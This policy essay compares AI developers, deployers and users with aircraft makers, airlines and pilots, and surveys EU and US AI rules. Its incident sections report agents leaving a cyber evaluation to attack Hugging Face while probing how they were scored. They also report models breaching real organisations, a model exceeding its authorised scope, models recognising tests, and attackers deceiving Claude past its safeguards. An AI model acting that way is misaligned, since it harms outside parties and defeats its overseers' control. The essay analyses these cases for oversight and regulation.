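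Lawsuits against manufacturers can be a clumsy way to divide responsibility. *Waypoints Looking Back*, a column from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), describes a pilot who crashed a Cessna while drunk. Cessna and several makers of its parts faced a $4.5 million claim, which they settled for $50,000 after four years of litigation. The columnist chose the case as an example of a frivolous lawsuit, so it doesn't show how common such lawsuits are.

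Courts have been much less willing to hold makers liable for harm that users cause deliberately. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a fertiliser and fuel bomb carried in a rented truck. Hay and Spier ask whether the fertiliser maker, the fuel company and the truck company should all be responsible. Victims sued fertiliser makers, but a federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1998, treating the bombers' crime as the legal cause of the deaths.

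Congress went further for guns with the *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2005), which bars most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Victims can still sue over some defects, or if a company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and the violation contributed to the harm. Families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception to sue Remington, whose insurers agreed to pay $73 million in 2022. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act barred a suit by Mexico, which had accused American gun makers of helping to supply Mexican drug cartels.

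The Act leaves makers little pressure to design guns that are harder to misuse, though its supporters reasonably argue that a company shouldn't pay for a stranger's crime when its product worked as designed. Federal law also excludes guns from ordinary consumer product safety regulation. It restricts a few types, such as machine guns, but otherwise relies mostly on rules about who may buy and own a gun.

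### Should makers pay for all misuse?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues for almost the opposite rule in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*. He thinks makers should usually be liable for misuse, even deliberate misuse, because some users of any popular product will misuse it and only the maker can change the product for every user.

He stresses that liability is not a ban. If a car maker had to pay for crashes, it would add the expected cost to the price, much as an insurer does, and look for ways to reduce it, perhaps by fitting a sensor that detects alcohol near the driver's seat. People would keep buying cars as long as the benefits exceeded the full cost. He opposes punitive damages, which exceed the actual harm, because they could stop a company from selling something worthwhile. He wants the same approach for AI companies.

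His main historical example is workers' compensation. American employers once paid for few of the injuries in their factories. After the law made them pay a fixed amount for almost every injury, whoever was at fault, they added guards to machines and enforced safety rules, and accident rates fell. This is a good example of what liability can do, but an employer has much more control over its workers than a maker has over its users. It can train, supervise and dismiss a careless worker. Hay and Spier draw the same distinction, noting that makers typically can't control how people use a product after the sale.

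The main difficulty with making manufacturers pay for malicious use is that it would not reduce the number of malicious users. One commenter on the product liability essay illustrates this by comparing car deaths with terrorism. If each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone and the maker must pay $10 million for each death, the price of a car rises by $1,000, people buy fewer cars, and fewer people die. If aircraft makers had to pay for terrorist attacks, air fares would rise and people would fly less, but there would be just as many terrorists.

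The comparison is slightly oversimplified, since liability might also have led Boeing to fit stronger cockpit doors before September 11. Still, it shows that holding makers liable helps only if they can do something about the harm, or if selling less of the product would reduce it.

Commenters also disagreed over whether full liability for September 11 would have bankrupted Boeing. One suggested $150,000 per death, a typical life insurance payment, or about $450 million for 3,000 deaths. Another used $12.5 million per death, or $37.5 billion, roughly the value of the whole company in 2001. Neither figure includes injuries or damage to buildings. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, even one of the world's largest manufacturers could be unable to pay the damages from a single attack.

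Wentworth proposes that sellers of very dangerous products should know their customers and insure against what those customers might do. The maker could then sue a malicious user to recover its costs, and would bear the loss only if the user couldn't pay. This would give makers a reason to refuse dangerous buyers, but rules about users would still be needed, and the maker would have to write and enforce them. Boeing or Cessna would have to decide who was fit to fly its aircraft, perhaps with its own examinations and medical checks.

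A company might do this well for its first customers. But the average small American aircraft is more than 24 years old, and many pilots buy or rent one from someone other than the maker. Cessna may never know about these pilots, but the FAA requires them to hold a licence whichever aircraft they fly.

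## Who is the designer and who is the operator of an AI system

An AI model usually passes through several companies before anyone uses it. Suppose a developer trains a frontier model, a software company builds a booking service on top of it, and a hospital buys the service. A receptionist asks the service to rearrange Tuesday's operations, and it cancels an urgent one. The model may have misread a date, the software company may have let the service cancel operations without confirmation, or the receptionist may have given a careless instruction. A regulator needs to know which of these parties correspond to the aircraft maker, the airline and the pilot before deciding who should have prevented the mistake.

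| Role in AI | What this party decides | Closest counterpart in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How to train the model, what it should refuse to do, what to tell customers about its limits | Aircraft maker |
| Deployer | What to use the model for, which data and tools to connect it to, who may use it | Airline, or a workshop that modifies aircraft |
| User | Which tasks to give it, and whether to rely on the results | Pilot |

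An AI developer fits the role of designer fairly well, but an aircraft maker knows that it is building an airliner, and the regulator approves the design for that use. A frontier model has no single use. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that other companies can build these models into many different products, possibly including safety-critical ones. They also warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A developer may therefore not know everything its model can do, let alone how customers will use it.

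A deployer that uses a model as supplied is much like an airline, in that it chooses the model, trains its staff and watches for trouble. A deployer that changes the model is more like a workshop that fits new equipment to an aircraft. In the United States, such a workshop needs a *supplemental type certificate* for a major change, so the law treats it as the designer of the part it changed.

Of the roles in AI, users are the least like their counterparts in aviation. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no more training than an airline passenger, and often knows no more about how the machine works. An accountant who uses a model to draft tax returns and checks every figure is more like a pilot.

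### When one party has several roles

Many AI developers run their models on their own computers and let customers send requests over the internet, whereas Boeing doesn't fly the airliners it sells. An AI developer can look for signs of abuse in those requests and close an account within minutes. It can also replace a faulty model for every customer at once, while airlines may need months to carry out an airworthiness directive. So the developer is partly an operator, and can prevent some harm that an aircraft maker would only hear about afterwards.

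But if someone asks a model to look for weaknesses in a computer network, the developer can't easily tell whether the network belongs to that person. A deployer that sells only to banks it has visited may be much better able to tell. So the party best placed to prevent misuse can differ between services that use the same model.

*Fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, changes the design after release. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) found that training even on ordinary, harmless examples could unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. The developer's tests no longer fully describe the fine-tuned model, and the law firm may not have the expertise to repeat them.

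A deployer can also make a model more dangerous without retraining it, by giving it new tools or wider permissions. Anderljung and colleagues therefore recommend that developers repeat their risk assessments when significant new information about a model's capabilities emerges after release.

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run or change the model privately. The developer can't monitor these copies or switch them off, and it can correct a flaw in a copy only if the copy's owner installs the new version. Nobody can withdraw a model with open weights the way the FAA can ground every aircraft of a type.

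### Part aircraft, part pilot

The largest difference from aviation comes from *AI agents*. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. The user sets the goal, and the agent carries it out, which in aviation is the pilot's role.

Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to reduce the company's storage bill, and it deletes the only backup of the customer records. If an employee had done this, most people would call it negligence. But the usual remedies for negligence don't work on a model, which has no money or career to lose. The developer can retrain it, which changes the design. The deployer can take away its permission to delete files. The manager can also give clearer instructions, but the purpose of an agent is to save people from specifying every step.

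In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA objects to describing AI as a pilot. It tells engineers to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, and states that "AI cannot be a copilot", although it can perform autopilot functions. The FAA gives two main reasons. Talking about AI as a person makes it unclear who is responsible for safety, because responsibility shifts from the human operator to the system's designer as machines take over human tasks. It also encourages pilots to expect human-like mistakes, while the system may fail in ways that no human would.

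The FAA's advice is sound on responsibility. If a developer could blame its AI agent the way airlines sometimes blame pilots, nobody would have to pay for the backup or fix the cause. But comparing agents to pilots is useful for testing, because an agent, like a pilot, will meet situations that nobody listed in advance, whereas an autopilot has a few functions that engineers can list.

Unlike pilots, agents built on one model also share its flaws, so a single bad habit can affect every customer on the same day.

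### What a licence for an agent would test

A pilot's licence covers knowledge, skill and fitness for duty. An equivalent examination for an agent would probably include:

- *Competence at the job.* Can the agent rearrange a surgical schedule correctly, including on unusual days?
- *Staying within its authority.* If the agent finds a password that would make the task easier, does it leave the password alone?
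- *Handling failures.* What does it do when a tool stops working or two records contradict each other? The Colgan captain passed his final checks but responded wrongly to an unexpected stall warning, so the examiner should include surprises.
- *Stopping.* Does it stop when a person tells it to, and leave the work in a state that a person can take over?
- *Ignoring people who have no right to give it orders.*

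An agent would also need something like a pilot's type rating, because a model that is safe with access to a calendar may not be safe with access to a bank account. The licence would have to cover a particular model with particular tools and permissions. The developer could not pass the whole examination alone, because the deployer chooses the tools and permissions.

Passing the examination would not prove very much about rare failures. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one task out of 1,000. The chance that it completes 3,000 test tasks without one is

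0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An examiner who sees an AI agent complete 3,000 test tasks without a dangerous mistake can be about 95% confident that its true rate of such mistakes is below one in 1,000. But if customers give the agent a million tasks a day, a rate just below that limit would still mean nearly 1,000 dangerous mistakes each day. To show by testing alone that the rate is below one in a billion, the limit for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems, the examiner would need about three billion such results.

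The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. Examiners make the same assumption about pilots, but they have long experience of how people behave after passing a flight test and little such experience with AI agents. Some developers have also reported that their models can sometimes recognise a test, in which case good behaviour during the test may be poor evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

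### How aviation regulators approach machine learning

Aviation regulators already face a smaller version of this problem, because manufacturers want to use machine learning in flight systems. Engineers normally trace each piece of aircraft software to a written requirement and show that the software meets it. They can't do this with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from thousands or more weights that nobody chose individually. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on its machine learning work, says that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

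The FAA nevertheless expects its general rules to be adequate for models that do not change once in use, but engineers lack an accepted way to show that a neural network meets those rules. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. By August 2025 the committee had published a statement of concerns and a list of terms, and it aimed to publish its main guidelines in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

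The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed once in service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing as it operates. Engineers can assess a learned model before use, and each new version needs its own assessment. They can't assess every version of a learning model because it changes during use, and the FAA considers learning AI a matter for research. The FAA also wants companies to begin with low-risk uses, such as small drones and experimental aircraft, and build experience from there.

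EASA sorts AI systems by how much they do without a person. EASA (2026) describes four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1 | Assists with information or decisions | Decides |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Oversees it |
| 3 | Runs the operation | Intervenes rarely, or not at all |

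An agent that books travel while its user watches would be at about Level 2, and one that works unattended overnight would be at Level 3.

EASA proposed its first general specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and leave generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the public could comment until March 2026 and that EASA plans a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also published draft guidance on Level 3, where the human may be elsewhere or absent altogether.

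EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule that gives AI no operational authority in safety-critical settings. Regulators share the pilots' concern about systems that nobody can inspect, though pilots also have jobs to protect. Andrew Mitchell, the head of training at a flight school, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

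Researchers have found a way to make at least one kind of neural network safe enough to trust fully within its limits. A new collision-avoidance system for aircraft uses a table of the best advice for every possible encounter, computed in advance. The raw table needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, but a recent flight computer has about half a gigabyte. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to reproduce simplified versions of such a table. They checked each network against every entry and stored the correct answers for the entries it got wrong in a small extra table, which the system consults first. Their best networks got at least 97% of the entries right, and the extra table corrected the rest. The combined system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times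 smaller for vertical ones.

This comparison works because engineers already have the right answer for every entry in the table, though it covers only those points, not every value between them. Nobody can write a table of every situation an office agent might meet and the correct action in each. The evidence is weaker for systems without such a table. Christensen and colleagues report that engineers have made machine learning fit ordinary aviation methods only up to the middle of five levels of criticality, the one for failures classed as "major".

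Another approach, *run-time assurance*, might carry over better. It uses a simpler system to monitor a complex one and take over if the complex one goes outside safe limits. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transportation department's repository, assesses this method among others and calls for new standards specific to AI. A deployer can do something similar by putting an ordinary program between an agent and a bank account to block every payment above $500. Engineers can check that program thoroughly, however unpredictable the agent is. The deployer still has to work out the right limits, and limiting payments is much easier than limiting bad advice.

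EASA also suggests questions for regulators to ask applicants, including "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" This would have been a good question to ask about MCAS, and it applies equally to an AI company that relies on a busy user to read every step of an agent's work.

Drone regulation suggests who might hold the licence once a machine does most of the flying. Under the FAA's proposed rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, pilots would no longer need a traditional airman certificate. The organisation operating the drones would be responsible for training, and would have to employ a supervisor for overall safety and coordinators to monitor flights, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) describes a separate process for manufacturers to get the aircraft accepted as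 airworthy. Dropping the individual licence but keeping duties on both the maker and the operator would also suit AI agents better than a licence held by the agent, because a regulator can fine or close a company.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Recent AI incidents illustrate each of the four causes, though one could reasonably assign any of these incidents to a different cause. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the companies involved.

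In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that attackers had used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world. A small number of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September and believed the Chinese state had sponsored it, which China denied. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Some security researchers doubted that the attack was so automated and complained that Anthropic had published too little for others to check its account.

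This was malicious operation, since the attackers intended the harm. Anthropic both developed the model and ran the service, so it was best placed to intervene, and it eventually closed the accounts and warned the victims. A developer whose models were running on other people's computers could not have done either.

But the attackers got as far as they did partly by lying to the model about the purpose of the work, and the model's safeguards didn't stop them. One could therefore also call this a design that makes misuse easy. It is hard to judge how easy it was without knowing how many other attackers tried and failed. Better vetting of customers might have helped, although a government's spies can probably obtain convincing false identities. The targets could also have prevented some of the damage with better security.

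### Evaluations that reached real organisations

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can carry out cyberattacks, to learn how dangerous it is. In these tests, the model should attack only practice targets. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters.

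The breaches are most naturally described as negligence. Nobody intended to harm these organisations, and a competent tester checks that a practice range has no way out before attacking it. The operator here was whoever set up and ran the evaluation, and that party could have prevented the breaches most easily. Licensing ordinary users would not have helped, because the models were still in testing. Aviation has a similar period of risk before certification, when test pilots fly an unapproved design, and the FAA requires special permission for those flights.

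Some would partly blame the models. A human security tester who noticed the target was a real company would normally stop and call someone. If a model could have detected this but continued anyway, its design has a weakness. However, a model tasked with attacking may have had little reason to treat a real target differently from an imitation, and testers try to make imitations realistic. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, so it evidently thought the testing needed correction, whatever it concluded about the models.

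### Hugging Face and GPT-6.1 Astra

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, someone attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI determined that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation scored its results.

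It makes sense to classify this mainly as a design flaw, because no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They departed from their task to better understand the score, and too many did so to dismiss the behaviour as an isolated error. This matters for a company that relies on one agent to check another, because copies of a model, like the two sensors that fail from a shared cause, don't provide independent protection. Here the agents were also communicating.

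But OpenAI was the operator as well as the developer. It ran the evaluation, its barriers failed, and it took a week after the attack ended to connect the attack to its own agents. A critic could fairly call that negligence. The remedy depends on whether the main problem was the model or the barriers. If it was the model, OpenAI needs to change how it trains models, and customers could see similar behaviour elsewhere. If it was the barriers, better isolation and monitoring might be enough. OpenAI could have acted on either, and a careful company would assume that both need work until it has evidence otherwise.

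According to Reuters, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope people had authorised. This, too, is a problem of design, but OpenAI found it before the public could use the model. The equivalent in aviation would be an aircraft that fails its certification tests. But OpenAI itself decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas Boeing can't decide for itself that a new airliner has passed.

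A model that sometimes exceeds its authority may still be safe for some uses where it has very little access. But a general release would have given the model to deployers who grant wide permissions as well as to careful ones, and only the developer could withhold it from all of them.

### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025 the social network X made it easy for users to edit pictures, including photographs other people had posted, with Grok, a chatbot from X's owner, xAI. Many users asked for sexualised versions of pictures of women, and in some cases of children, and Grok produced them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total depends on what counts as sexualised.

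Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, 2026. X had already restricted the feature to paying subscribers, and on January 14 it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

X had at first emphasised the users' responsibility, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The users acted deliberately, so malicious operation is part of the explanation. But this is also the clearest recent case of a design that makes misuse easy. The tool was next to the photographs, it needed no skill, and it carried out requests that a maker could easily have foreseen. So many people misused the feature that punishing them individually would have been slow, and many of the victims would have seen the pictures before the users were punished.

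xAI trained the model, and its own social network put the editing tool in front of users, so no other company could share the blame as developer or deployer. It could have tested the feature with obvious requests before release, or blocked such edits from the start. The change it announced in January came after the harm and didn't require any new discovery about how people behave.

Some of these users could have turned to other apps that make the same kind of picture, as OxyContin users turned to heroin. But probably far fewer people would search for such an app than would try a button beneath a photograph, so a stricter design would likely have prevented much of the harm instead of moving it elsewhere.

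## What AI laws and bills ask of developers and of users

Since December 2, 2026, companies may not offer an AI tool in the European Union that readily turns photographs of real people into realistic nudes, unless they have adequate safeguards against misuse. Organisations may not use any AI tool for that purpose either. The ban therefore applies separate tests to design and operation.

Few other AI rules do this. Most of the rules now in force for frontier models apply to developers, and the EU has postponed its main duties for organisations that use AI. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so states have started regulating AI themselves (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

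### One ban with two tests

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added the ban to the EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI. A supplier breaks the ban if it intends the tool to make child sexual abuse material or intimate pictures of people without their consent, or if such material is a foreseeable result that users can reproduce and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards.

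Legislators' examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) suggests that a supplier relying only on its terms of use would find it hard to show that its safeguards are adequate.

An organisation that uses the tool breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make such material. Suppose a clothing shop makes catalogue pictures with an image generator that has weak safeguards. The supplier may be breaking the law, but the shop is not, even if the generator once produces a nude by accident.

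The ban goes further on deliberate misuse than the FAA's rule on crew errors, which doesn't require manufacturers to plan for malicious acts. But it doesn't cover pictures of adults in revealing clothes, which Grok also produced, if no intimate parts are visible. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone who makes a banned picture at home would answer to national criminal law instead. Companies that break the ban face the Act's fines for prohibited practices, which Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

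### What the EU has postponed

The Act's two main roles are the *provider* and the *deployer*. Under the amended text (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), a provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. The Act's term "operator" covers both, along with importers and distributors, so it is much broader than the same term in aviation.

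The Act comes closest to aviation's two-part structure in its rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. Before selling one, the provider must assess its risks, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It must also document the design, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the requirements. For most of these uses the provider checks compliance itself, so the Act delegates more to providers than the FAA did to Boeing.

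The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. If the system seems to pose a serious risk, the deployer must stop using it and report the problem. National authorities can order a provider to correct a dangerous system, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that customers already have, which is close to grounding an aircraft.

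None of these duties applies yet. The July amendments moved the date for most high-risk uses to December 2, 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts to August 2, 2028. Legislators said technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date will generally fall under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. AI in aircraft mostly falls under aviation law instead of the Act.

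The amendments also weakened the nearest thing in the Act to compulsory training for operators. Since February 2025, providers and deployers had been required to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, and can comply without showing that their staff have learned anything. Legislators wanted to reduce the burden on smaller companies, and a single standard for every kind of company would have been hard to write.

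### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU has not postponed its rules for developers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. These developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce any *systemic risks* (large-scale risks to the public), report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

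A developer doesn't need approval before releasing such a model. Since August 2, 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

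The Act generally doesn't cover research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. It does cover testing in real-world conditions, but legislators probably had planned trials in mind. It is less clear how the Act would apply to a cyber evaluation that was meant to stay on a practice range but reached a real company.

### State laws in the United States

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single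 incident involving certain dangers, such as weapons that can kill many people.

A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and the larger developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with the full set of duties.

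SB 53 requires a company to keep the commitments it publishes but largely lets the company choose them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy for its real decisions. If so, an official who checks whether Anthropic follows the framework may learn little about the policy.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's, although New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state's law lets officials block or recall a model. Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315, from early 2026,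 with these two as laws that promote transparency.

Colorado went further in regulating users with its 2024 AI law, which gave duties to both developers and deployers of systems that make important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. But on May 14, 2026, before the main duties took effect, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

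### Federal orders, promises and bills

President Trump has mostly tried to limit state regulation. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A later executive order, in June 2026, moved "incrementally towards a greater role for government in AI", in Amodei's words. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't expand the powers over companies that Congress has granted them.

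On September 29, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so no regulator can penalise a company that breaks it.

The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers would have to assess safety continually, hire independent auditors and report incidents. The bill's strongest provision, described in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*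 (2026), would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

The original bill would have barred states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but left them free to make rules for deployers and users. In November, Trahan proposed keeping any state law that is stricter than the federal one. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

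The table compares the main laws with the accord and this bill.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Before release | In use | Power to block or recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Providers and deployers | Risk assessment, documentation, proof of compliance | Providers monitor and correct; deployers oversee and report | Yes |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers | Documentation; testing for the most powerful models | Incident reports and risk reduction for the most powerful models | Yes |
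| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Published framework and report on each model | Incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Much as in California | Faster incident reports | No |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls and outside audits | The same | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers | Safety assessments and audits | Incident reports | Only for imminent catastrophic risk |

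Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and their leaders want to pass AI legislation, but the president can veto it. With 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House to override a veto if everyone voted.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

The proposal that Amodei published alongside his June essay (Anthropic, 2026) shows what he meant by FAA-style regulation. It would cover developers that build models taking more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

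These thresholds determine which developers are covered. Suppose a start-up trains a model using 5 × 10²⁵ operations, earns $100 million and spends $300 million on research. The EU would presume that the model poses a systemic risk, but the model is too small for California's law to apply and the company is too small for Anthropic's framework. If a company with a $2 billion research budget trained the same model, Anthropic's framework would apply but California's law still would not.

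Developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk:

- help with biological weapons;
- offensive cyber operations;
- loss of control over an AI system;
- automated research that could make the other three worse.

The developers would have to publish the results when they release a significantly more capable model, and a report on their overall risks every six months. They would also have to protect their models against theft and report critical incidents within 15 days. One type of reportable incident has no obvious counterpart in aviation: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

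An independent evaluator would then review the unredacted versions of the developer's reports, question the developer and use its most capable models. The evaluator would publish its own opinion, including any disagreement about the level of risk. To keep evaluators honest, Anthropic suggests that they could receive money from a common industry fund, and that a government agency could rate them and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that no company could choose a lenient one. These arrangements would make evaluators more independent than the Boeing employees who make findings for the FAA.

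Anthropic is less definite about the power to block a model. It offers legislators a set of options instead of one design. In the main option, a government agency could act if:

- the developer hadn't completed and published the required reports or evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe that remained despite the safeguards.

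The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse of this power, legislators could require the agency to go to court first. They could also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

That last restriction would make the agency considerably weaker than the FAA. If the agency's own experts noticed a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed, they would have no grounds to intervene, whereas the FAA can withhold a type certificate because its own engineers aren't satisfied. Under this option, a developer could also release a model without approval unless the agency had found a violation. The agency's power therefore looks more like the FAA's power to issue airworthiness directives and ground aircraft after approval than like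 type certification.

The framework places no duties on ordinary users or on companies that deploy someone else's model. Its second half instead asks governments to make society harder to attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such measures would help against malicious users whatever model they had, including one from a developer the rules don't cover.

### Amodei's five principles

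By November Amodei wanted more, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes from all five. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) is hostile to the plan but summarizes the last two principles more fully.

1. *Risk assessment.* A developer would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, not only before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
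2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block its release, its internal use or even its training, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outsiders would work inside each frontier company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
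4. *A speed limit.* A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first.
5. *Pacing.* An agency would set levels of capability and the safety and security measures required at each. It would block any model that reached a level without the measures.

The first two principles would bring the law closer to aircraft certification, and in one respect make it stricter than certification. An aircraft maker needs the FAA's permission to fly a prototype but not to build one, whereas Amodei would let the government stop a developer from training a model. This makes some sense because developers use new models internally before anyone else does, and several of the incidents of 2026 happened during evaluations.

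Embedded evaluators resemble the FAA inspectors assigned to an airline, although Amodei's model for them is bank supervision. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to give such evaluators access. According to thezvi, the companies are doing useful things but aren't giving the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. FAA inspectors don't depend on an airline's goodwill for access in the same way.

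The speed limit has no close counterpart in aviation, because airliners aren't used to design later airliners. If a developer finished training a model on March 1 and a 60-day waiting period began that day, the model couldn't work on later models until April 30, which would give people time to study it first. The agency could lengthen the period, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for work on safety and security. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January.

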